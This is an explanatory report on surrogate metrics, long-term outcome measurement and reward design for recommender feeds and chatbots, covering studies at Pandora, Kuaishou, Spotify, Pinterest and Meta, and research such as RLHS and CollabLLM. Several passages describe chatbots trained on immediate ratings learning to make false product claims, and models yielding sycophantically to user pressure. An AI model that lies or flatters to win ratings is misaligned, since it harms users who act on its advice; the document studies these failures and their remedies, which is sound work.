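The simplest way to predict daily active users in six months is to look at daily active users this week. Sigerson and colleagues call a short-run version of the target an autosurrogate, and the experts at their workshop agreed that more elaborate indexes often fail to improve on it. An autosurrogate captures every effect on visits that has already appeared, including effects that nobody thought to measure separately. It is also easy to explain, which matters because managers lose trust in an index with dozens of inputs if nobody can tell them why a prediction moved.

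The experts mostly judged surrogates by whether they led to the same launch decision as the long-run result. Estimating the size of an effect is harder. For social media, they estimated that half of a ranking change's effect on daily active users appears in a month. At that rate, the six-month effect is about 6.6 times the effect after one week. The margin of error grows by the same factor, so a measured gain of 0.03% ± 0.05% becomes a predicted gain of 0.2% ± 0.33%, and the change could either help or harm. An autosurrogate also fails for clickbait if people visit more often for a few weeks before they lose patience.

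Some targets have no good short-run version. A seven-day test can't measure monthly active users, and it would record few repeat holiday bookings because few people book more than one holiday in a week. Early revenue can also be a poor guide to later revenue. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports a case where a surrogate index worked better. After one month, the index's estimates were indistinguishable from the measured effect on revenue over 18 months. Targeting customers based on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the existing policy. Sigerson and colleagues caution that the comparison between targeting by the index and targeting by the true outcome had little statistical power.

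### Why past behaviour misleads

A company that fits an index to past users compares different kinds of people. People with plenty of free time use an app more this week and are more likely to still be using it in six months, but getting someone to use the app more doesn't give them more free time.

This can reverse the sign of a prediction even when a change affects retention only by changing how much people use the product. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a change that increases use among people who would have stayed anyway and reduces it among those close to leaving. Suppose 900 loyal users spend 10 hours a week on an app and have a 98% chance of staying, while 100 wavering users spend 4 hours and have a 50% chance:

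| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly hours per loyal user | 10 | 10.5 |
| Weekly hours per wavering user | 4 | 3.6 |
| Average weekly hours | 9.40 | 9.81 |
| Loyal users who stay | 882 | 882 |
| Wavering users who stay | 50 | 45 |

In the earlier data, each extra hour is associated with a chance of staying that is 8 percentage points higher. An index based on hours alone therefore predicts that retention will rise by about 3.3 percentage points, but retention actually falls by 0.5. Including a good measure of loyalty from before the test would fix this, but companies may not have one. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a version of the method for cases where traits like loyalty are not observed.

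Pandora's long advertising experiment provides the clearest evidence of how far ordinary user data can mislead. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, report that the experiment covered almost 35 million listeners over 21 months, from June 2014 to April 2016. Pandora randomly assigned listeners to get three, four or six ad breaks an hour, with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads in each. The researchers then took the listeners who had got the normal number of ads and tried to estimate the same effects without using the experiment:

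| Source of the estimate | Listening time per extra hourly ad | Days active per extra hourly ad |
|---|---|---|
| The experiment | −2.1% | −1.9% |
| Comparing people who heard more and fewer ads | −3.5% | −1.1% |
| The same, adjusting for age, area and earlier behaviour | −6.3% | −4.2% |
| Differences in advertisers' demand across areas and age groups | −11.5% | −8.9% |
| Following the same people over time | −6.6% | −2.4% |

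The last method covers only people who were already active before the experiment. For them, the experiment gives −2.3% and −2.1%.

Adjusting for more characteristics made the estimates worse. One likely reason is that advertisers limit how often one person hears the same ad. People who listen for many hours run out of available ads and then hear fewer per hour, so hearing fewer ads appears to lead to much more listening.

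In the experiment, each extra ad per hour raised the chance of being a paying subscriber to the ad-free version at the end by about 0.14 percentage points, but it also raised the chance of having stopped listening by 0.34 points. The non-experimental data wrongly suggested that more ads reduced the number of subscribers.

Goli and colleagues did not test a surrogate index, so their results show how strong the confounding can be but not how often an index fails. The estimates from all their methods correctly showed that ads reduce listening. Sigerson and colleagues describe a workshop where two organisations reported that indexes built from user data usually led to the same decisions as long-run results. A biased index may be good enough to decide whether to launch a change but not to decide how many ads to play.

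In this experiment, the effect on listening tripled over time and settled only after 12 to 15 months. Only about 18% of the final loss came from people listening for less time on the days they used Pandora. The rest came from people who listened on fewer days or not at all, so hours per active day would have been a poor surrogate. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later Pandora experiment in which the effect on listening again took more than a year to settle, while the effect on subscriptions took less than six months.

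### Noise that looks like a relationship

A company can avoid comparing different kinds of people by checking, across past experiments, how the effect on a short-run measure relates to the effect on the long-run outcome. It needs at least as many long experiments as there are measures in the index, and few companies have enough.

The pattern can also come from chance. If random assignment puts more enthusiasts in the treatment group, that group will click more this week and visit more in six months, even if the change did nothing. Sigerson and colleagues note that we still find strong relationships between measures across experiments after reshuffling who counts as treated, which removes any true effect.

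Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and it is negative if one tends to rise when the other falls. Across experiments:

observed covariance = covariance of true effects + covariance of noise

Suppose the changes that raise clicks tend to reduce long-run use, with a covariance of −0.2, while the noise in the two measures has a covariance of +0.5. The observed covariance is the sum, +0.3, so raising clicks appears to increase long-run use. Running more experiments of the same size would only make the company more confident in the wrong answer. Bibaut (2024) warns in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* that this bias can be large when true effects are weak, however many experiments there are. Larger experiments reduce the bias because they reduce the noise. With ten times as many users in each, the covariance of the noise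 falls to +0.05 and the observed covariance becomes −0.15.

Another solution is to split each experiment's users at random into two halves. The company measures the effect on clicks in one half and the effect on long-run use in the other. If one half happens to get more enthusiasts, that doesn't influence the measurement in the other, so the average covariance goes back to −0.2. However, each half has fewer users and gives a noisier estimate, so the company needs more experiments to see the pattern clearly.

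Removing the shared noise can be a mistake when a company only wants to choose between short-run measures. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) gives an example with two measures, A and B. The true effects on the long-run outcome have a covariance of 1.0 with the true effects on A and 0.8 with those on B, so A is the better measure. The noise adds 1.0 to the covariance for A and 0.4 to the covariance for B, so the observed covariances are 2.0 and 1.2. Subtracting the noise's contribution reduces the gap from 0.8 to 0.2 but leaves almost all the uncertainty that comes from having few experiments. The company would then need about 16 times as many experiments to pick the better measure just as reliably.

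Provenzano studied 262 experiments at the online fashion retailer Zalando and found that measures with more shared noise also tended to be better guides to customers' long-run value. In simulations based on these experiments, a method that did not correct for shared noise ranked two measures correctly 82% of the time, compared with 64% for the strongest correction and 85% for a mild one. The uncorrected method could go wrong with clickbait, because people who click more also tend to use a service more in the long run, but changes that favour clickbait raise clicks while reducing long-run use. When Provenzano set the shared noise to zero in the simulation, the uncorrected method ranked the measures correctly 60% of the time. A company would have to check its own experiments before deciding whether to use a correction for ranking measures, and it would still need one to estimate the size of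 an effect.

### When a company acts on the surrogate

A surrogate that predicts well can stop doing so once teams try to raise it. Sigerson and colleagues call this metric gaming. Suppose that in past tests, changes that brought 100 more people back on day 7 also brought 40 more back on day 60, because those changes made the product better. A team now sends everyone a notification on day 7, and 1,000 more people open the app. The surrogate predicts 400 more users on day 60, but the notification didn't make the product better, so there may be no gain.

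This can happen even when nobody is trying to game the surrogate. If a team tries a hundred ideas and launches the ten that raise the surrogate most, it will tend to pick some that also help the product and some that raise only the surrogate. A training process that searches through thousands of possible rankings would probably find ones that raise only the surrogate faster than a team could.

The workshop's experts generally agreed that an index works well only for the kind of change it was built on. An index built on notification tests could badly mislead a ranking team, and after a few years it might be out of date even for another notification team. Companies therefore have a reason to keep running a few long experiments after they have a surrogate they trust. Old evidence that a surrogate worked is also less reassuring, because it may date from before teams were trying to raise the surrogate.

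### Tests that include creators

All of these methods predict what would happen to users if the supply of content stayed the same. Both groups in an ordinary A/B test share the same creators, so even a better surrogate can't detect a loss of creators.

Randomising creators instead causes a different problem, because they compete for the same viewers. Suppose 20 creators share 1,000 views equally, so each gets 50. A company boosts 10 of them, who then get 60 views each while the others get 40. The test shows a 50% advantage, but if the company boosted all 20, each would still get 50 views.

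One remedy is to randomise groups of people who mostly watch each other's posts, so that a creator and most of their audience get the same version. Nandy, Venugopalan and colleagues explain in *A/B Testing for Recommender Systems in a Two-sided Marketplace* (2021) that such tests lose statistical power as users and creators become more densely connected. Their alternative, developed at LinkedIn, combines the rankings that creators would get under each version. *Producer-Side Experiments Based on Counterfactual Interleaving Designs for Online Recommender Systems* (2023) also studies how to merge treated and untreated creators' items into one list.

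A company can also randomly split its viewers and creators into two separate markets. Viewers in each market see only that market's creators, so boosting creators in one can't take views from creators in the other. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) describes a live test that assigned users and creators together and used the number of daily active creators as its main measure.

Separating markets can itself change what people watch. In *The Price of Isolation*, a paper from Snap, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this design with the same ranking everywhere, so any difference had to come from the isolation. They kept the share of viewers at 10% and cut the share of creators available to them from 70% to 10%. Time spent watching content from new and unfamiliar creators fell by 12.3%. The effects across the whole feed were about a tenth as large, but tests of support for new creators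 need to measure the kind of viewing that fell most.

Shen and colleagues explain part of the loss by the smaller choice of content. A feed shows the best match it can find, and the best of 100 videos is usually worse than the best of 1,000. Whether a larger platform solves this depends on how common outstanding matches are. If match quality follows an exponential distribution, keeping a tenth of the videos costs about 24% of the best match's value when there are 10,000 to choose from and 16% when there are a million. If a few matches are vastly better than the rest, the loss approaches:

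loss = 1 − p^(1/α)

Here p is the share of videos kept, and a lower α means extreme matches are more common. With p = 0.1 and α = 10, the loss is about 21% regardless of the platform's size.

Two equally small markets should lose about the same amount, so comparing them can still be fair. But a boost for new creators may work differently when viewers have fewer good alternatives. Isolation also separates niche creators from some of their fans, which alone could push them below their viability threshold.

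Testing on whole countries or language communities avoids much of this problem, because most creators and their viewers are in the same one. If a company changed the ranking in ten countries and left it alone in ten others, creators in the first ten would face the new ranking for most of their audience, and researchers could see which creators left and what the others made. But 20 countries is a small sample. If the percentage change in the number of active creators normally varies across countries with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average changes in the two groups would have to differ by about 9 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

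These tests would also have to last months, since creators need time to notice a change in their audience and decide what to do. A company could look for early signs that a creator will quit, such as longer gaps between posts, but it would need a long experiment to find out whether these signs work as surrogates.

### What carries over to chatbots

Sigerson and colleagues think chatbots may pose a similar prediction problem, where the change being tested is to the model or its standing instructions instead of a ranking. The surrogate index would be calculated the same way. Choosing the measures is harder, because a shorter conversation may mean that the chatbot solved the user's problem or that the user gave up.

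Past data may also go out of date faster for chatbots. An update can change a chatbot's accuracy, tone and memory at once, so the same early behavior may lead to different long-run outcomes with this year's model than with last year's. To build up a set of long experiments, a company would have to keep serving old models to some users for months after replacing them for everyone else.

Training makes metric gaming a more direct risk, because it changes the model to raise the chosen signal. In Meta's experiment with hearts, for example, the 28% gain from training was only about 280 extra hearts per million answers. Even if giving hearts caused people to return, that gain would raise the odds of returning by about 0.02%, based on the relationship Meta observed between hearts and retention. The chatbot's excessive goodbyes could have reduced return visits by more than that.

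A surrogate index can predict outcomes other than retention. Athey and colleagues used theirs to predict employment. A chatbot company could ask people six months after advising them, including those who had stopped using the chatbot, whether they had followed the advice and how things turned out. It could then look for early signs of advice that turned out well.

Measuring how AI answers affect what websites publish requires the same kind of design as measuring how a feed affects creators. A search company could hide AI summaries on randomly chosen topics for a year, rather than from some users, and count the new pages that appear on each topic. Publishers that cover many topics might move their writers to the ones without summaries, which would exaggerate the effect unless the company randomised whole groups of related topics.

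## Which corrections have been tried, and how well did they work?

A company can correct a short-term reward by choosing a better early signal or by making the reward depend on later behaviour. Both have increased return visits in live tests of feeds, though usually by less than half a percent. Researchers have tested similar corrections in chatbots, but mostly with simulated users. None of these tests measured whether people were better off months later.

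### Asking users about what they see

A survey can show whether a video suits a particular person, which a clickbait score can't, but only a tiny share of views lead to an answer. To use surveys in ranking, a company therefore has to train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered.

*Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, all at Meta, describes a survey on a large social media platform. After randomly chosen videos, including ones people had skipped, the platform asked users how likely they were to return to view more posts like the one they had just seen. It collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025.

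The answers helped predict who would come back the next day. A model that used people's past activity, their behaviour that day and details of the content was right 78% of the time. Adding the survey answer raised this to 83%. Two other survey questions, about whether a video was worth the user's time and whether it matched their interests, did not significantly improve the predictions.

The platform then turned the answers into a ranking rule:

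1. It counted "likely" and "very likely" as a yes, counted "unlikely" and "very unlikely" as a no, and dropped neutral answers.
2. It trained a model to predict a yes from information it has about every user and video, such as predicted likes, past interactions and topic.
3. For each candidate video, the model estimates the probability p that the user would say yes.
4. A video with p above 0.76 gets a fixed bonus. A video with p below 0.38 gets a penalty that grows as p falls.

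Suppose the bonus is 0.05 and the penalty is 0.5 × (0.38 − p). A video with a score of 0.70 and a p of 0.18 drops to 0.60. A second video with a score of 0.60 and a p of 0.80 rises to 0.65 and now ranks above the first. The researchers chose the thresholds so that about 80% of the bonuses and 60% of the penalties would go to the right videos.

Predicted survey answers contain less information than real ones. The survey improved the forecast because people's answers were only weakly related to any single engagement signal, such as likes or comments. But the model that predicts the answers relies heavily on such signals, so it probably misses much of what made the survey useful.

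In a 14-day A/B test, the new ranking had these effects:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% (±0.026) |
| Like rate | +0.169% (±0.100) |
| Skip rate | −0.188% (±0.085) |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6% (±1.3) |
| Reported content | −1.36% (±0.11) |

The paper also calls these changes percentage points, which would make no sense for sessions. The gain in sessions is about three for every 10,000, and the lower end of its margin of error is close to zero. The fall in complaints is much clearer. In an October 2025 preprint, Bakhshi and colleagues presented the survey as a way to capture users' longer-term intentions, but the version published in 2026 states that the results don't by themselves establish any longer-run value to users.

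Meta described a similar system for Facebook Reels, its short-video feed, in January 2026. Meta surveys users about how well a video matches their interests, and a small additional model predicts their answers from the main ranking model's existing forecasts. Meta had previously used a simple rule to identify matches. Of the videos the rule picked, 48.3% were real matches, and it found 45.4% of all matches. The new model raised these figures to 63.2% and 66.1%.

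In A/B tests with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta reports that retention also improved, but doesn't say by how much or how long the tests ran. The survey ratings are weaker evidence than the other measures because we would expect them to improve under a ranking designed to improve them.

The gain in retention is a little surprising, because Bakhshi and colleagues found that answers to a nearly identical question about interests didn't help predict who would return the next day. Both results can be right, because a feed full of well-matched videos could bring people back more often even though a single one may reveal little about whether someone will open the app tomorrow. Outsiders can't check this, since the company ran both sets of tests on its own platforms.

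### Rewarding a return visit

The short-video app Kuaishou rewards its ranking system directly for how soon people come back, a method described in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023). Kuaishou scores videos with a weighted formula like X's, but uses reinforcement learning to choose the formula's eight weights each time the app requests more videos for a user. The app then shows the six highest-scoring videos.

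The reward for these choices arrives late. Someone may scroll through a dozen batches of videos, close the app and return ten hours later, and the system has to work out which batches made a difference. It uses a second model, called a critic, to estimate the discounted total of all the gaps between future visits:

T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

T₁ is the gap after the current visit, T₂ the gap after the next one, and so on. In the live system γ is 0.95, so the horizon is roughly 20 visits. If a user always returns after 10 hours, the total is 10 / (1 − 0.95) = 200 hours.

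If the user stays away for 14 hours after a visit, the critic's estimate for the last batch of that visit moves towards 14 + 0.95 × 200 = 204. Its estimate for each earlier batch moves towards its estimate for the batch after it, with no discount within the visit. A single visit can't show which batch put the user off, but over millions of visits, weights that tend to come before long gaps get worse estimates, and the system learns to avoid them.

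Most of the variation in these gaps comes from things unrelated to the videos, such as sleep and work, so Cai and colleagues divide each gap by its predicted length. They also train separate systems for very active and less active users, so that the more active group's habits don't dominate. They still give the systems some reward for watch time, likes and comments, which arrive sooner and make learning easier.

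Kuaishou compared this system with an older method of searching for good weights. After about 100 days, people opened the app 0.45% more often and there were 0.2% more daily active users. The gains grew slowly for the first 80 days and then jumped, so a two-week test would have missed most of the effect. Cai and colleagues don't explain the jump.

Most of the improvement may not come from the longer horizon. In a simulator that the researchers built from a public dataset, users returned after an average of 2.036 days with the older method and 1.892 days with the full system. Extending the horizon from one visit to about ten accounted for only 0.04 days of that 0.144-day improvement. The rest came from using reinforcement learning to minimise return time and from the techniques for handling noise and delay.

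### Recommending shows that people stick with

Spotify looks further ahead than Kuaishou but gives each recommendation credit for much less. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, describe a system for recommending podcasts that a user has never tried. Its score for each show is:

chance of a first listen × (1 + expected number of later days with a listen)

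The second part, called stickiness, covers roughly the next 60 days. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of trying show A and would then listen on two more days, so A scores 0.10 × 3 = 0.30. The user has only a 6% chance of trying show B but would come back to it on nine more days, so B scores 0.06 × 10 = 0.60. A myopic policy recommends A because the user is more likely to try it, even though B has the higher score.

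The system credits a recommendation with all of the user's later listening to the recommended show, but not with listening to other shows. This is reasonable for shows that are new to the user, because people seldom find a particular show by themselves. Spotify checked this by choosing recommendations for a group of users without displaying them. These users were about a tenth as likely to discover the chosen show as users who saw the recommendation. For a show that someone already follows, the system would have to subtract the listening that would have happened anyway. Maystre and colleagues worked out how to do this but had not yet tested it on users.

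In the first live test, each user got one recommendation on the home screen. For 37% of users, every version of the system picked the same show. Among the rest, the long-term version led to fewer first listens than the short-term version but 81% more minutes spent on the recommended show over 60 days. Median listening time rose by a similar amount, so the gain did not come only from a few heavy listeners.

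The 81% applies only to the recommended show. A nine-week test of a whole shelf of recommendations gives a better idea of the effect on ordinary use. In the eighth week, people with the long-term version spent 1.7% more time on podcasts across the app. The number who had found a show they kept listening to was 5.4% higher. The effect took many weeks to build, so early results would again have understated it.

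This second test measured only podcast use, so some of the extra listening may have replaced music. The score also doesn't account for whether a show needs more listeners to stay in production, which could matter a lot to a niche creator.

Counting only the recommended show is partly a way to cope with noise. When Maystre and colleagues compared two recommendation policies by the total time users spent on podcasts over 60 days, they couldn't tell the policies apart, even with about 2.56 million users. They calculate that their narrower method can need up to 120,000 times less data. But it can't detect when a recommendation that people enjoy displaces something they would have enjoyed more.

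### A cheaper substitute at Pinterest

Reinforcement learning needs a lot of data, and a company may have to redesign the reward for each part of its app. Pinterest, where people browse and save images, has tried a simpler method, described in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026). The company looked for behaviour within a visit that tends to precede lasting use, then trained its existing ranking models to predict that behaviour.

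The researchers began with people who had been active on no more than one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them were then active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. At first, nearly every kind of activity seemed to predict this change. After the researchers accounted for how many images each person had seen, saving images and exploring related ones in depth still predicted more lasting use, but brief interactions with many different topics predicted less.

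Pinterest then rewarded recommendations that led to downloads and screenshots later in the same visit. In a test of three to four weeks, weekly active users rose by about 0.1%. The method adds at most 5% to the time each training step takes, and setting up a new reward takes about two days instead of three weeks.

Another reward at Pinterest penalised images that people opened and closed again within a second. The overall figures for the main feed improved at first, but longer measurement showed that retention and engagement were getting worse among less active users. These users decide faster than regular users, so the one-second limit treated some of their useful visits to an image as mistakes. Pinterest cut the limit to half a second for this group. In a month-long test of the new version, total time on the app rose by 0.35%, and the number of active users rose in both groups.

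The evidence for the reasoning behind these rewards is weaker than the live results. Wang and colleagues argue that deeper actions lead to longer visits, which lead people to return sooner. They acknowledge that their evidence is observational, and people who like Pinterest would stay longer and return sooner anyway. Pinterest sets the weights so that immediate engagement stays level while retention improves. This makes the rewards easier for a company to accept, but rules out changes that reduce engagement for several weeks before their benefits appear, as YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos did.

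None of the three companies reports whether users were glad they used its service more. A ranking that made visits more satisfying would bring users back sooner, but so would one that strengthened a habit or made their tastes easier to satisfy.

### Judging advice after its consequences

Users normally rate a chatbot's advice before acting on it, so the rating depends on their guess about how things will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose simulating the outcome of the advice before asking for the rating.

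Researchers have tested collecting ratings after a simulation shows the user what happens when they follow the advice. They used a simulated shopping assistant, among other advisers. The assistant can see the features of three products, while the customer has to ask about them. Suppose the customer wants a television with 8K resolution and none of the three has it. A false claim that one does might earn five stars at the end of the conversation, while an honest answer might earn three. If the simulation continues until the customer has bought the television and found out the truth, the false claim might earn only one.

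The researchers scored how well each customer did. A customer scored −1 for buying a product that lacked what they needed and 0 for buying nothing. A customer who bought a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price they paid, so paying $1,000 when an $800 model would have done scored 0.8.

When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, customers became more satisfied as training went on, but their actual results got worse and ended below zero, meaning they would have done better to buy nothing. When it was trained on ratings given after the simulated outcome, satisfaction and results improved together. Similar patterns appeared when the chatbot recommended restaurants and university courses.

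Simulated outcomes can be useful even if they come from the chatbot's own model of the world. Whether a television has 8K resolution does not depend on what the chatbot said about it, so lying no longer earns a better rating. But if the simulation wrongly predicted that frank advice would end badly, the chatbot would still learn to avoid giving it. Shopping is an easy case because the experiment includes a table of correct facts, which is not available for decisions such as whether to leave a marriage.

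Liang and colleagues trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, with a larger Llama model playing the customers and judging the answers. They also ran an online study and report that human participants got better results from the version trained on simulated outcomes and were more satisfied with it.

### Rewarding the whole conversation

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) extends the reward to the end of the conversation. Ordinary RLHF encourages a chatbot to give a full answer straight away, even if the request is vague. Asking what the user wants may get a lower rating at that moment but save several rounds of corrections.

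To score a possible reply, the researchers have a second model play the user and continue the conversation for a few turns. They repeat this to get an average, using the following score:

task success + rating for interactivity − penalty for length

Suppose someone asks a model for help with an article. If the model writes a draft immediately, the conversations that follow average 0.5 for success and 0.4 for interactivity, minus a penalty of 0.6, for a total of 0.3. If it asks who the intended readers are, they average 0.6 for success and 0.7 for interactivity, minus a penalty of 0.4, for a total of 0.9. Training then makes the model more likely to ask the question, even though the question contains none of the article.

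The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B in this way and tested it with simulated users. They also tried simply instructing the original model to ask questions when it needed to:

| | Similarity of document to the target (BLEU score) | Code that passed its tests | Hard maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Instructed to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
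| Trained on simulated conversations | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

Instructions alone produced more than half of the improvement in documents but only about a quarter of it in maths. The model given only instructions sometimes asked unnecessary questions.

Wu and colleagues had 201 people write documents with different assistants. With the trained model, satisfaction was 17.6% higher and people spent 10.4% less time.

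The method requires a lot of computing. If a developer compares two replies and simulates three continuations of each, with two turns per continuation and two messages per turn, every comparison needs 24 extra messages. When Wu and colleagues compared different horizons, they looked at most three turns ahead. The reward then covers more than a single answer, but it still doesn't cover anything that happens after the conversation ends.

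### What chatbot companies say they do

The corrections companies have announced mostly concern single answers or the decision to launch a model. OpenAI's promised sycophancy tests and xAI's lower reward for harmful answers could stop flattery before it reaches users, but neither measures what happened to people who followed a chatbot's advice.

In *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that companies should offer at least one mode trained and evaluated for users' long-term well-being. Users could choose whether to turn it on and whether the chatbot should carry out requests, think problems through with them or challenge them like a coach. The chatbot would have to give reasons when it disagreed, and the user could overrule it.

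The proposal would measure success by later outcomes, such as less regret or steady progress towards a goal. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that these are hard to train on. A thumbs-up is immediate and tied to one answer, but if someone feels better after three months, the cause is hard to identify because they may have had hundreds of conversations and started a new job. Companies also have commercial reasons to prefer the faster signals. Many charge by use or set retention targets, and the best outcome for a user may be to need the chatbot less.

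This work argues for a product but doesn't test one. Making the mode optional avoids forcing criticism on people who don't want it, but the people who choose it will probably already value frankness. Someone who believes a chatbot's praise has little reason to switch. A company could learn more by prominently offering the mode to a random group of users, then following everyone in that group and in a control group, whether or not they turned it on.

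### Resisting pressure without ignoring evidence

Training a chatbot to agree less can also make it worse at admitting mistakes. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested four small open models on factual and mathematical questions. When a model's first answer was right, the researchers suggested a wrong one and asked if it was sure. When its first answer was wrong, they gave it a note with evidence for the right one. A good model would keep the right answer and change the wrong one.

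Before any correction, three of the models gave up between 50% and 74% of their right answers under pressure, while Qwen3-8B gave up only 17%. All four fixed between 54% and 64% of their mistakes when a note gave them evidence, but fewer when the same note appeared as the user's opinion.

The researchers then trained the models on pairs of better and worse replies. Some pairs taught a model to resist pressure, others taught it to accept evidence, and a third version of the training used both. For Llama-3.1-8B on a set of fact-checking questions, the changes in percentage points were:

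| Training | Right answers abandoned under pressure | Mistakes corrected after a reference note | Mistakes corrected after the user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| Accept evidence | +4.2 | −12.5 | +9.1 |
| Both | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |

This is one of the worst cases, but the problem was common. Across the four models and four sets of questions, training against pressure reduced yielding in 12 of 16 combinations. In nine of those 12, the model also became less willing to accept at least one form of evidence, although some of these drops were only a point or two. Training models both to resist pressure and to accept evidence improved both skills in nine of the 16 combinations.

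Whether a correction helps overall depends on how often users are right when they challenge an answer. Suppose a chatbot gives up 40% of its right answers under pressure and corrects 60% of its wrong ones after seeing evidence, and training cuts both rates to 20%. If users challenge 100 answers, of which 80 are right, training raises the number of right answers after the challenges from 60 to 68. If only 50 of the challenged answers are right, training lowers it from 60 to 50. A test that contained only unjustified challenges would show an improvement in both cases.

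Ma and colleagues found that many of the same internal parts of a model are involved when it yields to pressure and when it accepts evidence, which may be why the two behaviors are hard to separate. They tried adjusting the models' internal activity to change only one of the two behaviors, with modest gains in some models.

The evidence notes in these tests always supported the right answer, but real users also bring misleading evidence, which a model should reject. Leading chatbots are much larger than the models tested and may separate the two skills better. Still, a company that measures only sycophancy could easily miss this kind of damage.

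### Letting users say what they want

All these corrections leave the company to decide what a good result is. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) proposes a standard for feeds, based on what users say they want when they have time to think. Each platform could choose how to meet it.

Under the proposal, the best evidence of what users want comes from settings that let them state their preferences, but only a fraction of people use these settings. Where that evidence is missing, a platform could look at which accounts people choose to follow, or survey some users and predict everyone else's answers. It could also ask a small group of users to study the options in depth, and apply their conclusions more widely. The proposal doesn't name a law or regulator that would enforce any of this.

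By this standard, Kuaishou's return times and Spotify's later listening would not be enough, because both companies use people's behavior to infer what they want. The Facebook Reels survey comes closer, since users directly judge whether a video interests them. The question about returning to see similar posts is less clear, because someone who wishes they could stop scrolling might truthfully answer "very likely".

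As a check, the institute suggests that outsiders survey people about whether they regret their time on a platform or feel they have lost control of it. Suppose a new ranking raises the number of people who return each day from 600 to 630, but the number of those who regret their time there rises from 120 to 190. Retention is up 5%, while the number who return without regret has fallen from 480 to 440. The survey would miss people who are worse off without realising it, such as someone who followed bad advice from a chatbot they trust.

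A regret survey also needs many answers to measure the effect of a single change. With 1,000 people in each group, the rise from 20% to 30% in this example would be far too large to be due to chance. But most live tests produce tiny differences. If about a quarter of users have regrets, each group would need roughly 58,000 answers for a difference of half a percentage point to exceed the margin of error. Meta collected about that many answers to one question in two months, so a large platform could measure regret in its own A/B tests. An outside survey could identify a platform that many people regret using, but probably not which ranking change was responsible.
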